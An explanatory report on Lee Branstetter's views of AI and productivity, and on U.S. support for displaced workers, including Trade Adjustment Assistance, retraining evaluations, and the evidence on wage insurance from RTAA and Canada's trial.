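# Lee Branstetter on wage insurance and support for workers displaced by AI

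## What Branstetter argues

Lee Branstetter is an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies technological innovation, international trade and the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). He expects new technology to make the American economy more productive, and he thinks the United States should do more for the workers it displaces. Economists define displaced workers as people who lose an established job because their employer closes, moves or no longer needs the work done. One way to help them is wage insurance, which temporarily pays part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay.

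Lee Branstetter is a professor of economics and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College, according to his faculty profile, *Lee Branstetter*. He was the senior economist for trade and investment at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2011 and 2012, and a nonresident fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington, from 2013 to 2024. He has also directed the Future of Work Initiative at Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society. One of the initiative's aims is to develop policies that spread the benefits of innovation more widely, according to the university's *The Future of Work Initiative*.

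Branstetter's proposals are easy to confuse with his institute's aims. Carnegie Mellon's prominent researcher on wage insurance is Branstetter's colleague Brian Kovak, whose work the university has publicized alongside Branstetter's.

### Why a lost job can lower pay for years

Most displaced workers find new work in a reasonable time, but people who had spent many years with one employer often do much worse. LaLonde (2007), in *The Case for Wage Insurance*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, based his argument on these workers because their new jobs often pay far less than their old ones.

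Part of the explanation is that experienced workers are paid extra for knowledge that matters mainly in their own job, such as the quirks of one plant's machines, and the next employer won't pay for it. Technology can also destroy the value of knowledge that any employer would once have paid for. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, from Issues in Science and Technology, the MIT economist David Autor gives the example of the taxi driver who knows every street, now that everybody has a map on their phone. Autor thinks such specialists will find other work, but probably not work that pays as well.

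Unemployment insurance (UI), the joint federal and state system that pays part of lost wages for a limited time while a person is out of work, covers only part of what displaced workers lose. In Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024), the commentator Chris Farrell said UI wasn't enough because workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs have substantial earnings losses, longer spells of unemployment and less wealth. For example, if a machinist who earned $1,000 a week accepts a new job at $700, UI may have helped during the search, but the household is then short by $300 a week, or $15,600 a year, for as long as the gap lasts. Wage insurance with a replacement share (the fraction of the gap that it covers) of one half would add $150 a week for a limited period.

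Congress created a separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman and Kovak explain that it also covers workers who lose hours or wages because of imports. Losing a job to software does not qualify a worker for TAA.

### The case for faster growth

Branstetter set out his optimism about technology in *The Case for an American Productivity Revival*, a June 2017 policy brief for the Peterson Institute written with the economist Daniel Sichel. They predicted that growth in American labour productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, would return to 2% or more a year, after averaging only 0.5% since 2010. Ten years at 0.5% raise output per hour by about 5%, while ten years at 2% raise it by about 22%. They saw growth at the higher rate as a solid foundation for steady wage increases.

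Much of their reasoning is about measurement, and Timothy Taylor quotes the key steps in Conversable Economist's *The Ingredients for a US Productivity Revival* (2017). Government statisticians tracked progress in computer processors with a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same chip over time. This worked as long as old chips got cheaper whenever a better one came out, because the price cut roughly indicated how much better the new one was. From the mid-2000s, Intel held its posted prices roughly steady even after launching more powerful models, so the index registered hardly any improvement. Sichel, David Byrne and Stephen Oliner instead built a hedonic index, which relates a chip's price to its performance. Their index showed prices still falling fast, which meant that innovation in semiconductors had been far quicker than the official figures suggested.

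Branstetter and Sichel made a similar correction to investment. Business spending on buildings and equipment had been shrinking as a share of the economy since the 1970s. They found that total investment's share had been fairly stable since the late 1970s once they included intangible investment, which covers software and research but also training, brands and the organization of the firm.

Better measurement of chips and investment doesn't raise output, so Branstetter and Sichel looked to four developments as sources of growth: improvements in the healthcare system, wider use of robots, a revolution in online learning, and the globalization of invention, as more countries contribute new technology. They put these into a standard growth accounting framework, which divides growth in output per hour into the parts due to capital, workers' skills and better technology. They judged a pace of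 2¼% a year "eminently plausible".

In Taylor's account, their policy ideas follow from the same sources of growth. They wanted robust federal funding of basic science, stressed how much immigrant scientists and entrepreneurs contribute, and defended open trade. They also proposed a body that would certify educational technology through randomized trials, much as the Food and Drug Administration certifies drugs. The last proposal comes closest to a retraining policy. It might well make training cheaper and better, but it is meant for learners in general and doesn't entitle displaced workers to any support.

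The brief's forecast of a productivity revival is now dated. It came out years before ChatGPT, and the revival was at best slow to arrive. In a paper from about 2024, Branstetter and his co-authors still described aggregate productivity growth as stuck at slow rates.

### What happened at firms that invented AI

That paper belongs to a project that Branstetter has run for years with Dean Alderucci, a Carnegie Mellon researcher and former patent lawyer. The project's best-known numbers come from a 2020 draft, *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, in which Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues reported that firms with AI-related inventions had 25% faster employment growth and 40% faster revenue growth than comparable firms. The Economist cited the work, and Carnegie Mellon University then summarized it as a finding about firms that "used even basic AI". That summary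 is wrong, because the firms had patented AI inventions. The mistake matters for displaced workers because firms that merely bought and used AI are a different and much larger group.

Around 2024, Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues, again including Branstetter, reworked the study under the same title. They trained a set of machine learning models to recognize AI patents, using about 2,000 patents, half of them AI-related. They then ran the models on all US patents granted from 1990 to 2018 and identified 52,896 AI patents under their strict definition. Using a Census Bureau crosswalk, they linked about 85% of these patents to firms. Finally, they tried to pair each of these firms with one that had no AI patents and was as similar as possible in industry, size, age and location. They found a match for 87% of the firms with AI patents.

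Employment at the inventing firms, relative to their partners, averaged 13.8% higher after the first AI patent application than before it. By the fifth year the gap was 27.4%. This result looks fairly solid because employment in the two groups had moved together before the application. The average gain of 16.4% in revenue per employee looks less solid. The inventing firms were already catching up with their partners in the two years before they applied, and in four of the five years afterwards the change since the application year was too small to distinguish from chance.

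Alderucci and colleagues are right not to claim strongly that AI caused any of this. Firms that decide to develop AI probably differ from other firms in other ways, and the matching didn't account for how inventive the firms already were. Firms that invent AI are also rare and large. In 2018 there were about 2,600 of them among six million American firms, and they had an average of 657 employees, compared with 17 for firms in general. The patent data end in 2018, so the study doesn't cover generative AI.

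A more basic problem for anyone worried about displacement is that a firm can grow by selling software that lets its customers employ fewer people. Its own payroll goes up, while the jobs disappear at firms outside the study. A more recent Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (David, de Souza and Schommer, 2026), also links AI patents to faster growth, but again at the firms that hold the patents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, is more relevant to displacement because it studies firms that adopt AI. It finds that demand falls for the tasks most exposed to AI, but growth at the adopting firms offsets most of the loss, so total employment changes little. That is good news about the number of jobs, but less so for workers whose occupation shrinks while their firm hires for a different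 one.

Branstetter's team also studied pay. In 2020 they reported that AI inventions appeared to widen wage inequality inside the inventing firms, but in the later draft the effect mostly vanishes once they compare each firm with its matched partner. Their earnings data include a worker in a given quarter only if that person was also on the payroll in the quarters before and after. Workers who lose their jobs drop out of the data, so the result doesn't show how displaced workers fare.

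### Displaced workers and the safety net

Faster productivity growth helps the machinist on $700 a week, but on its own it does not make up the loss quickly. If wages rise with productivity at 2% a year after inflation, and the machinist's pay rises with them but never recovers in any other way, it would take about 18 years, a large part of a working life, to get back to $1,000. At 0.5% a year, it would take more than 70 years.

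In *The Case for an American Productivity Revival* (2017), Branstetter and Sichel accepted that the innovations behind faster growth would also displace workers, and concluded that the country should strengthen its safety net rather than cut it. In American usage, "safety net" includes programs as different as unemployment insurance, food aid and public health insurance, so a person could agree with this conclusion and still reject wage insurance.

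A guest on the podcast 3 Takeaways used translation to illustrate the usual pattern of gains and losses. When translation gets cheaper, many customers each gain a little, and translators lose a lot. If the total gain is as large as Branstetter expects, the country can afford to compensate the losers, but whether it does so is a political choice.

Displaced workers appear mostly in passing in the AI papers. The 2020 draft summarizes a 2017 National Academies report, whose expert panel thought that particular occupations and groups of workers could suffer significant disruption in the short run. The bluntest wording is in a footnote to the later draft, on the loss of middle-skill jobs in recent decades: workers who could not compete for highly skilled work "have fallen down the skill ladder", and their wages have declined.

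Alderucci and colleagues also argued in 2020 that official statistics are too crude to track where firms are using AI. This is a problem for any policy meant to soften AI's effects, because "one cannot target what one cannot see". It is most serious for a programme designed like TAA, where help depends on tracing the job loss to a particular cause.

The damage from AI is still hard to see. In a 2026 brief, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found effects more nuanced than an imminent "AI jobs apocalypse" and some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. Even generous help for displaced workers would not reach graduates who never get a first job, because they have no job to lose.

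### Globalization as a warning

The comparison with trade comes from *Is AI Shrinking the Middle Class?*, an undated episode of Carnegie Mellon's podcast series *Consequential* featuring Branstetter, Autor and Frank Levy of MIT, and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. According to the producers, many economists worry less about mass unemployment than about polarization, meaning the loss of jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Experts warn that "we've seen this movie before with globalization", and that without a smart policy response the hardship will also deepen the country's political divisions. The producers credit this warning to "experts" as a group, so the quotation can't be attributed to Branstetter himself, though the view would be natural for a former White House trade economist.

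Neither the producers' description of the episode nor the abstract of the 2017 brief mentions wage insurance, TAA or retraining by name, so neither gives a replacement share, duration or cost. One can safely credit Branstetter only with the general view that technology will bring large gains but harm some workers, and that the safety net should therefore be stronger, while the detailed designs are other people's work.

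The limited evidence gives no sign that Branstetter has changed his mind. *The Impact of AI Invention*, his undated two-page summary of the patent research, asks the federal government to keep funding basic AI research, support graduate education, let more foreign graduates of American AI programmes stay to work, and make sure that safety regulation does not impede innovation. The list does not include displaced workers, but he was writing about productivity, so the omission is weak evidence of a retreat. He does say that AI invention leads to growth in employment rather than decline, which is stronger language than the drafts use, although he concedes that he cannot confirm the effects are causal. None of these texts is dated 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how he judges the latest AI systems.

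The comparison with trade is strong on the size of the harm. The guest on 3 Takeaways said that China's rise as an exporter directly eliminated a million or more manufacturing jobs, and that the workers did not quickly find better ones. But lawmakers and experts had foreseen that trade would displace workers, so the lesson can't be that nobody in Washington saw it coming. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that they set up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) precisely because they expected some people to lose their jobs. The programme was almost forty years old when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

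## How Trade Adjustment Assistance and retraining work, and where they fall short

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China cost the United States as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, compares these figures in a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth and concludes that a programme can work for the people who use it and still fail if most of the people who need it never get into it.

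### From layoff to classroom

Suppose the machinist from the earlier example, who made $1,000 a week, lost that job in 2019 because the plant's customers had switched to imports. Under the rules described in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018), nobody at the plant could get help unless someone petitioned the Department of Labor on the workers' behalf within a year of the layoff. Any three workers, the employer, a union or a state career centre could file the petition.

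Stettner's (2021) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance to Respond to the Pandemic Economy and Beyond*, gives a rough sense of how many workers this step could miss. Manufacturing lost 582,000 jobs in 2020, yet successful petitions covered only 22,000 more workers than in 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, since the pandemic probably caused most of those losses.

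Next, an investigator in Washington decided whether trade was to blame. Investigators could subpoena company records, and they checked whether the firm had lost sales to imports, moved production abroad, or was a supplier or customer of another firm that had done either. This took 61 days on average. Petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63% of them. The approval rate depended heavily on who was in charge. For more than six years after 1962, the government approved no applications. Under the Reagan administration, approvals fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982.

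Approval covered everyone the plant laid off within a set period, but each worker still had to sign up. The package was generous by American standards. It paid for training, usually for up to two years, and provided up to 130 weeks of income support. It also included a tax credit for health insurance, help with moving costs, and wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over.

Even so, most certified workers never used it. Baicker and Rehavi (2004) report in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* that the department certified roughly 145,000 people in 2001 and 33,000 took up benefits. A later evaluation put the share who took up benefits at 25% to 45%. These figures probably understate interest in the programme, because the certified total is an estimate that includes people who kept their jobs or quickly found others.

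The main reason may be that Congress had, since 1988, generally required workers to train in order to receive income support. The payments matched unemployment insurance, which averaged about $280 a week in the mid-2000s. To collect them, a machinist offered a job at $700 a week would have had to turn it down and live on much less for up to two years. James (2007), in *Maladjusted*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, took the low numbers as a sign that displaced workers want new jobs as quickly as possible. Leibenluft adds that some workers could not find good courses, and that people had to choose a new career while still reeling from losing their old one.

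Most workers who enrolled in training finished it. But Stettner reported that, in a 2012 evaluation, only 37% of those who completed a course got a job in the field they had studied. Those who did earned $5,000 to $6,000 a year more.

### Closed to new applicants

Newly displaced workers cannot take these steps today. Congress let the programme's authorization lapse, and the government has been winding it down since 1 July 2022. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor still stated on its website that it may not accept new petitions or rule on old ones until further notice. Only workers whom it had certified and who had lost their jobs by 30 June 2022 can get help.

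The cut-off also shut out thousands of people who held a certification but were still at work on that date. They included about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). Workers and their representatives kept sending petitions, and 1,147 were waiting by March 2025 for an investigation that the department is not allowed to carry out. These petitions cover 192,296 workers by the petitioners' estimates, including workers at Google, Cisco and Workday as well as at clothing makers and seafood processors.

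Congress still provides some money because workers who entered the program before the deadline have a lifetime right to training. It provided about $790 million in 2017 and about $47 million in 2026, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million. Most of that would keep local offices ready to serve any workers who come in. The department would rather serve trade-displaced workers through the same system as everyone else.

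WITA (2024) called the prospects of renewing the program "decisively dim" after two Congresses had failed to do so. In March 2026 the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2026) published a bill that would restore the law as it stood on 30 June 2021 and let a single worker file a petition. The department's September notice implies that Congress had not enacted the bill by then.

### The same steps after a layoff caused by AI

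Suppose an employer buys an AI system from another American company to handle a customer service team's calls. The employer has lost no sales to imports and moved no work abroad. If three of the agents petitioned for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the investigator would have to turn them down, even if Congress had revived the programme in its June 2021 form, which covered service workers. If the employer had moved the same calls to the Philippines instead, all three could have qualified, although they would have been no worse off.

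Layoffs can be hard to classify because a firm may automate and move work abroad at the same time. Hyman warns that the cases investigators found hardest to judge may involve both. The department's 2027 budget document lists industries hit by "AI-automation" among those whose former workers still use TAA, but those workers qualified because the department had certified a trade-related loss.

That leaves the agent with unemployment insurance, usually for up to 26 weeks, and the general services for dislocated workers under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law on job training. Stettner put average spending on training at $13,623 per participant in TAA and $2,861 in the WIOA services. The TAA figure comes from a report for 2019 and the WIOA figure from a study that ran from 1999 to 2011, so inflation explains some of the difference. But even if the WIOA figure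 is doubled, TAA spent more than twice as much.

The loss of income support may matter more than the smaller training budget. The Labor Department valued TAA's income support at an average of $23,000 per worker, on top of $13,000 in training. Brookings describes TAA as the only American adjustment programme for displaced workers that offers both. An agent who wants to become a nurse could find a course through WIOA, but her unemployment benefits would normally run out long before she finished it.

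### Hyman's natural experiment

It is hard to tell whether the extra money helped, because workers who got TAA differed from those who didn't. For example, recipients tended to come from industries that were losing business to imports. In a simple comparison in Hyman's data, approved workers earned $964 a year less after the training period than workers whose petitions had failed.

Hyman got around the problem by using differences between the investigators who reviewed petitions. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to investigators' caseloads, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval, depending on which investigator handled their petition. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases that they had approved. He then compared workers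 within narrowly defined industries and adjusted for investigators' experience and specialization. Having an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. Leniency was almost unrelated to workers' earnings or other characteristics before the layoff, which suggests that the assignment was close to random.

He linked the petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years after the decision their cumulative earnings were about $50,000 higher than those of similar workers who were denied because they were assigned a stricter investigator. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The estimate is an average across all approved workers, including the many who never enrolled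 in training, so trainees probably gained more.

The yearly gain was largest soon after training and had disappeared by the tenth year. To find out why, Hyman grouped states by how long their TAA participants typically trained. The gain faded only in states with short training. He concluded that short vocational courses had taught skills that employers wanted at the time but that soon became outdated. This is plausible, but workers weren't randomly assigned to states, and states that paid for longer courses may have had better colleges or healthier job markets.

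TAA also seems to have helped people leave places with little work. Among workers from counties with high unemployment, approval raised the chance of moving to another local labour market by about 20 percentage points and the chance of changing industry by about 28.

The programme benefited workers much more than taxpayers. Hyman estimated that it returned 0% to 9.1% a year to society, after allowing for the economic cost of raising taxes. The extra tax revenue did not cover what the government spent. He regards the range as a lower bound, partly because many approved workers never enrolled.

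Hyman leaves open whether the results apply to automation. Caution is warranted because his earnings data end in 2011, his sample mostly represents stand-alone factories, and he left out anyone who had earned $50,000 or more a year before the petition. Many of the office workers AI might displace earn more than that.

More recent evidence is encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees' earnings gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024 among those from occupations highly exposed to AI. Most of the increase came from moves into less exposed occupations. But these trainees hadn't necessarily lost their jobs to AI, and occupations that looked safe in 2024 may not stay safe.

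### Why other evaluations found losses

Most earlier studies were discouraging. The research firm Mathematica found in 1981 that TAA had done little to reduce workers' losses, and its next evaluation found that training had no substantial effect on earnings in the first three years. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen cited three evaluations that showed no wage gain and urged Congress to let the programme expire.

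The most damaging evaluation of TAA was a 2012 study by Mathematica, commissioned by the Labor Department. Mathematica matched TAA participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment insurance, and followed them for four years. It estimated the program's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, about half of that fell on the participants, who were $26,837 worse off even after counting their benefits.

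TAA's defenders usually object that four years is too short, because participants could spend two or more of those years in training. That is a fair objection to comparing total earnings over the period, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. In Hyman's data, the gains appeared soon after training ended, so participants should have pulled ahead in yearly earnings by the fourth year. Leibenluft quotes the evaluators as saying that participants had roughly caught up by then, while Stettner says participants were still earning $3,000 a year less.

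Bad timing probably explains part of the rest. The workers in the 2012 evaluation lost their jobs just before the Great Recession. Those who claimed only unemployment insurance could look for work while employers were still hiring, whereas many trainees finished their courses during the recession. The two groups may also have differed in ways the evaluators couldn't observe. People who expect to find a job next month have little reason to sign up for two years of training, so TAA may have attracted workers with worse prospects.

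Hyman's comparison handles that last problem much better, so his result deserves more weight on whether TAA raised earnings. The studies' findings on value for money are closer than their headline numbers, because the bottom of his range is zero.

Better courses might improve the return on retraining. Leibenluft points to research on sectoral training, in which providers work with employers to prepare people for specific jobs in demand locally. This training has had large and lasting benefits, though it is fairly expensive and depends on employers who are hiring.

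### Extending the programme to technology

Many reformers have tried to get rid of the case-by-case investigation. A 2007 bill from Senators Max Baucus and Olympia Snowe would have opened TAA to a whole industry once the Labor Secretary certified more than three petitions from it. Stettner proposed skipping the investigation whenever an employer documents that it has moved jobs overseas.

The Century Foundation, the think tank where Stettner worked, wanted assistance to cover job losses from technology and major changes in government policy as well as trade. The Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation and check it against information about each layoff from a group or an individual. This would be quicker than investigating every employer. But someone would still have to decide which occupations belong on the list, and an occupation can shrink for several reasons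 at once. Leaving out the doubtful occupations would exclude people who had lost their jobs to AI, but including them would let in people who had lost theirs for other reasons.

Leibenluft would rather make aid too generous than too strict. He argues that TAA's designers and administrators focused so much on excluding the wrong workers that they failed to help those the program was meant for. If help isn't universal, he would presume that workers in high-risk occupations are eligible and set a deadline, counted in days from the layoff, for approving assistance. He also suggests a fund that grows with the number of displaced workers, perhaps paid for by taxes on those who profit most from AI.

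But he prefers a mostly universal programme, with extra help for workers displaced by AI. Otherwise the government could give far more to a well-paid professional displaced by AI than to a low-wage worker who lost a job for some other reason.

James had made a similar complaint about TAA in 2007. She wrote that for every worker displaced by imports or offshoring, 30 others lose their jobs for reasons such as new technology, changing tastes and domestic competition. She considered people displaced by technology "no more or less worthy" of government support than those displaced by trade, and saw no case for a special programme. Baucus and Snowe had argued that lowering trade barriers is a policy choice, unlike technological change. James replied that governments also choose to allow new technology and domestic competition. Her argument is stronger on fairness, as the customer service agent's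 case shows.

But treating everybody alike can mean helping everybody. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022) recommended keeping the programme, dropping the trade clause and reaching more workers. James would not support this. She favoured portable health insurance and a more flexible labour market, and did not think it was the government's job to train workers. The fairness argument can't settle this disagreement about the role of government.

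Cost is a more practical obstacle. TAA cost about $966 million in 2006. If James's ratio is right and other displaced workers had signed up at the same rate for the same benefits, a universal version would have cost about $30 billion.

There is also a political case for keeping a separate program for trade, since Congress created TAA partly to win support for lower tariffs. The Cato Institute counters that critics of trade often push for both protection and TAA. Still, the political scientists Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful TAA petitions were less likely to ask for tariff relief.

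Long retraining won't suit everyone, whatever the eligibility rules. The median TAA participant was 52, which leaves fewer working years to earn back the cost of a two-year course. Leibenluft generally wants income support and training to go together, but for older workers he thinks the evidence favours wage insurance.

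## How wage insurance works and what it has achieved

An older worker can claim wage insurance without going back to school. For a limited time after starting a lower-paid job, the worker receives:

payment = replacement share × (old pay − new pay)

If the new job pays as much as the old one or more, the payment is zero.

### The American rules

The main American version was Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA), the wage insurance part of TAA. It paid workers aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. According to the State of Michigan's *Re-employment Trade Adjustment Assistance* page, the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year, and the total benefit could not exceed $10,000.

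A 55-year-old whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 received half the $10,000 gap from RTAA, or $5,000 a year (about $417 a month). This raised the worker's pre-tax income to $40,000 a year for two years, and then the payments stopped. They totaled $10,000, which was exactly the cap, so the cap didn't reduce them. If the machinist whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $700 was over 50, payments of $150 a week would have reached the cap after about 67 weeks, before the two years were up.

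Workers whose new earnings exceeded the limit lost the entire benefit. A worker whose pay dropped from $90,000 to $49,000 could collect the full $10,000, while one whose pay dropped to $51,000 got nothing. Congress raised the earnings limit to $55,000 and the maximum benefit to $12,000 from 2009 to 2011, then lowered both again. The maximum benefit was $10,000 in both 2002 and 2021, according to a table in the U.S. Department of Labor's *When 20 CFR 618 Applies*, so inflation had reduced much of its value.

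The two years began when the worker started a new job or ran out of ordinary unemployment insurance, whichever came first (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Someone who found the $35,000 job six months after those benefits ended had only 18 months left, worth $7,500. State agencies calculated old pay from the hourly wage and hours in the last full week of work, leaving out overtime and bonuses. This stopped people from inflating their old pay, but a machinist who had relied on overtime was insured for less than the real loss.

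For petitions filed from July 2021, the law reverted to an older, stricter version (U.S. Department of Labor, *Operating Instructions for Implementing the Reversion Provisions*, 2021). Workers had to start a new job within 26 weeks of the layoff and choose between wage insurance and training. This version appears in *Title 19* of the U.S. Code. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), the March 2026 bill to revive TAA, instead builds on the rules in force before the reversion, which included RTAA.

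### What it does to a job search

Unemployment insurance stops when a person takes a job, which is when wage insurance starts. Hyman and his co-authors put the average unemployment benefit at $5,031 a quarter, or about $387 a week. If the machinist were receiving that benefit, accepting the $700-a-week job would raise his income by $313 a week. Wage insurance would increase that gain by almost half, to $463.

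Economists usually describe a job search by the lowest wage a person will accept, called the reservation wage, and by how hard the person looks. In the standard model that Hyman and colleagues use, wage insurance lowers the reservation wage and makes people look harder. Turning down the $700 job would also mean losing the $150 insurance payment. Holding out for a better-paid job is also worth less, because the payment shrinks as the new wage rises. A job at $800 instead of $700 would raise the machinist's total income only from $850 to $900.

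A drawback of this formula is that workers lost half of any raise until the insurance ended, because state agencies reviewed their wages monthly and adjusted the payment.

Returning to work quickly matters because wage offers tend to get worse the longer a person is out of a job. In the 2024 study, people who returned after one quarter recovered much more of their old pay than people who returned after two. The study acknowledges that some of this difference may be due to who finds work first, but other research also finds that long spells without work lower pay.

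### From proposal to programme

There is no meaningful private market for wage insurance. Hyman and his co-authors suggest that people who expected to lose their jobs would be the most likely to buy it, which would make it very expensive to provide.

The earliest proposal they found for a public scheme is in a 1984 chapter by Robert Lawrence and three co-authors for a Brookings Institution book. Lawrence and Robert Litan returned to the idea two years later in *Saving Free Trade*. In 2001 Lori Kletzer and Litan published *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety*. Kletzer, Litan and other supporters hoped that wage insurance would help people move from declining industries to growing ones, where they could learn on the job while the government topped up their pay.

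Congress created a pilot for older trade-displaced workers in 2002. Lael Brainard, Litan and Nicholas Warren argued for wage insurance again in 2005, this time in response to offshoring, and LaLonde's report on long-serving workers followed in 2007. Many of these plans resembled RTAA in the share of lost wages they would replace, how much they would pay and for how long, but some would have covered far more people.

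Few workers received anything from the pilot. Many had never heard of it, and it had a 26-week deadline and made workers choose between training and wage insurance. RTAA dropped both rules in 2009, but they returned in 2021. Over the 12 years in between, RTAA paid more than 30,000 people an average of about $5,600 each, or roughly $170 million in all, which is tiny for a federal programme but was enough to study.

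### What happened at age 50

The 2024 study is the first to estimate the causal effects of wage insurance in the United States. Branstetter's colleague Kovak wrote it with Benjamin Hyman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Adam Leive of the University of California, Berkeley. Carnegie Mellon's Block Center gave Kovak some support.

The three economists linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau records of workers' quarterly earnings in 24 states and the District of Columbia. This gave them earnings from 2007 to 2014 for 76,500 displaced workers from about 1,000 firms. Comparing recipients of wage insurance with non-recipients would have been misleading, because only workers who had taken a pay cut could receive it.

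They used the age limit of 50 instead, since younger workers could get TAA's other benefits but not wage insurance. People laid off just after turning 50 should otherwise be much like people laid off just before, and the two groups had similar earnings and backgrounds. The authors left out workers who turned 50 soon after the layoff, because those workers became eligible partway through.

The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove this effect, the researchers ran the same comparison on workers who could not get wage insurance at any age because the government had denied their petitions. Two years after the layoff, approved workers just over 50 were 8.8 percentage points more likely to have a job than those just under 50. Among denied workers, the older group was 7.7 points less likely to have one. The researchers' preferred estimate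 is the difference between these two gaps.

By that measure, eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the fourth. Workers who would otherwise have been out of work for almost six quarters returned about one quarter sooner. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, excluding the insurance payments, than workers just too young for the programme, who earned $68,630. That is a gain of 26.6%, about two thirds of which came from spending more time in work. The effects did not differ significantly by sex, race or education, or between counties with high and low unemployment. Hyman and colleagues reported the same headline results in a revised version in June 2024.

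The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the study as a working paper. A chart in the NBER's summary of *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* shows that, by the end of the fourth year, denied workers just over 50 had earned about $14,000 less in total than denied workers just under 50. That difference accounts for most of the $18,260 gain. Among approved workers alone, the gain would be only about $4,000.

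Subtracting the fall among denied workers at 50 is right if the looser disability rules affected approved and denied workers equally. Age 55 provides a good test, because disability rules loosen again then but wage insurance doesn't change. Approved workers just over 55 did worse than those just under it, and the gap was about as large as the one among denied workers at 50. This supports the adjustment, though it can't show that the looser rules at 50 affected both groups exactly equally.

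The effect is also surprisingly large for a benefit that many workers had never heard of. In a survey, only 53% of workers eligible for TAA knew about its wage insurance, and at most a quarter of 50-year-olds who used any TAA service received it. The researchers therefore focused on the roughly half of approved petitions where they expected the most people to claim. When they loosened or tightened that restriction, the earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000. Their model of job search predicts that wage insurance would shorten time out of work by about a month and a half, compared with the roughly three months they estimated from the data. The two figures are statistically compatible, because the estimate's margin of error runs from about three weeks to five months, but the smaller one may well be nearer the truth.

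In 2021 Hyman and Kovak, with two co-authors, found only small effects when they compared workers aged 50 to 54 with workers aged 45 to 49. The later paper explains that this comparison was biased because employment and earnings after a layoff decline steadily with age, and across a ten-year span this decline hides the jump at 50.

### Whether it paid for itself

The government also gained an estimated $10,818 per eligible worker over four years because people went back to work sooner. Slightly more than half of this came from paying less in unemployment benefits, and the rest came from tax on the extra earnings.

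They subtract from this about $2,970 in wage insurance payments and $149 in administrative costs. The $2,970 is probably too high, because they calculated it as if everyone who knew about the programme received the average payment. On these figures, the government gained a net $7,700 or so for each eligible worker. For comparison, they cite estimates that unemployment insurance gives recipients benefits worth 40 cents to $1 for each dollar of net public cost, and that TAA's training gives them $2.70.

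The conclusion that the programme pays for itself doesn't depend on the $18,260 figure, because it still holds in their calculations when they exclude denied workers and use only the smaller effects among approved ones.

That result may depend, however, on TAA's generous unemployment benefits. The authors count a full quarter of benefits as saved for each extra quarter in work. That makes sense for people who could draw extended payments for up to two and a half years. But where benefits stop after 26 weeks, the government saves nothing on benefits when someone finds a job after five quarters instead of six. The authors' simulations suggest that wage insurance would speed up the return to work almost as much with ordinary benefits, but the budget savings would be smaller. The extra tax alone would cover the cost if the estimated gain of $18,260 is right, but not if the true gain is nearer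 $4,000.

### Canada's trial

Canada tested wage insurance in the 1990s with a randomized trial, the Earnings Supplement Project. It offered displaced workers in five cities 75% of the difference between their old and new earnings for two years. Before any cap, a worker whose earnings fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would have received $7,500 a year, compared with $5,000 under RTAA. To qualify, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks.

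The trial had modest effects on employment and earnings, and few of the workers who received the offer collected a payment. Howard Bloom and his co-authors, who evaluated the trial, concluded from a follow-up survey that most people couldn't find suitable full-time work in time.

Random assignment is more reliable than a comparison around an age limit, so the Canadian result should be taken seriously. But the trial's deadline made it a test of a different policy. According to the revised version of the 2024 study, more than 40% of American workers who were eligible for wage insurance and found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so they would have received nothing under the Canadian rules. The trial was also small and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

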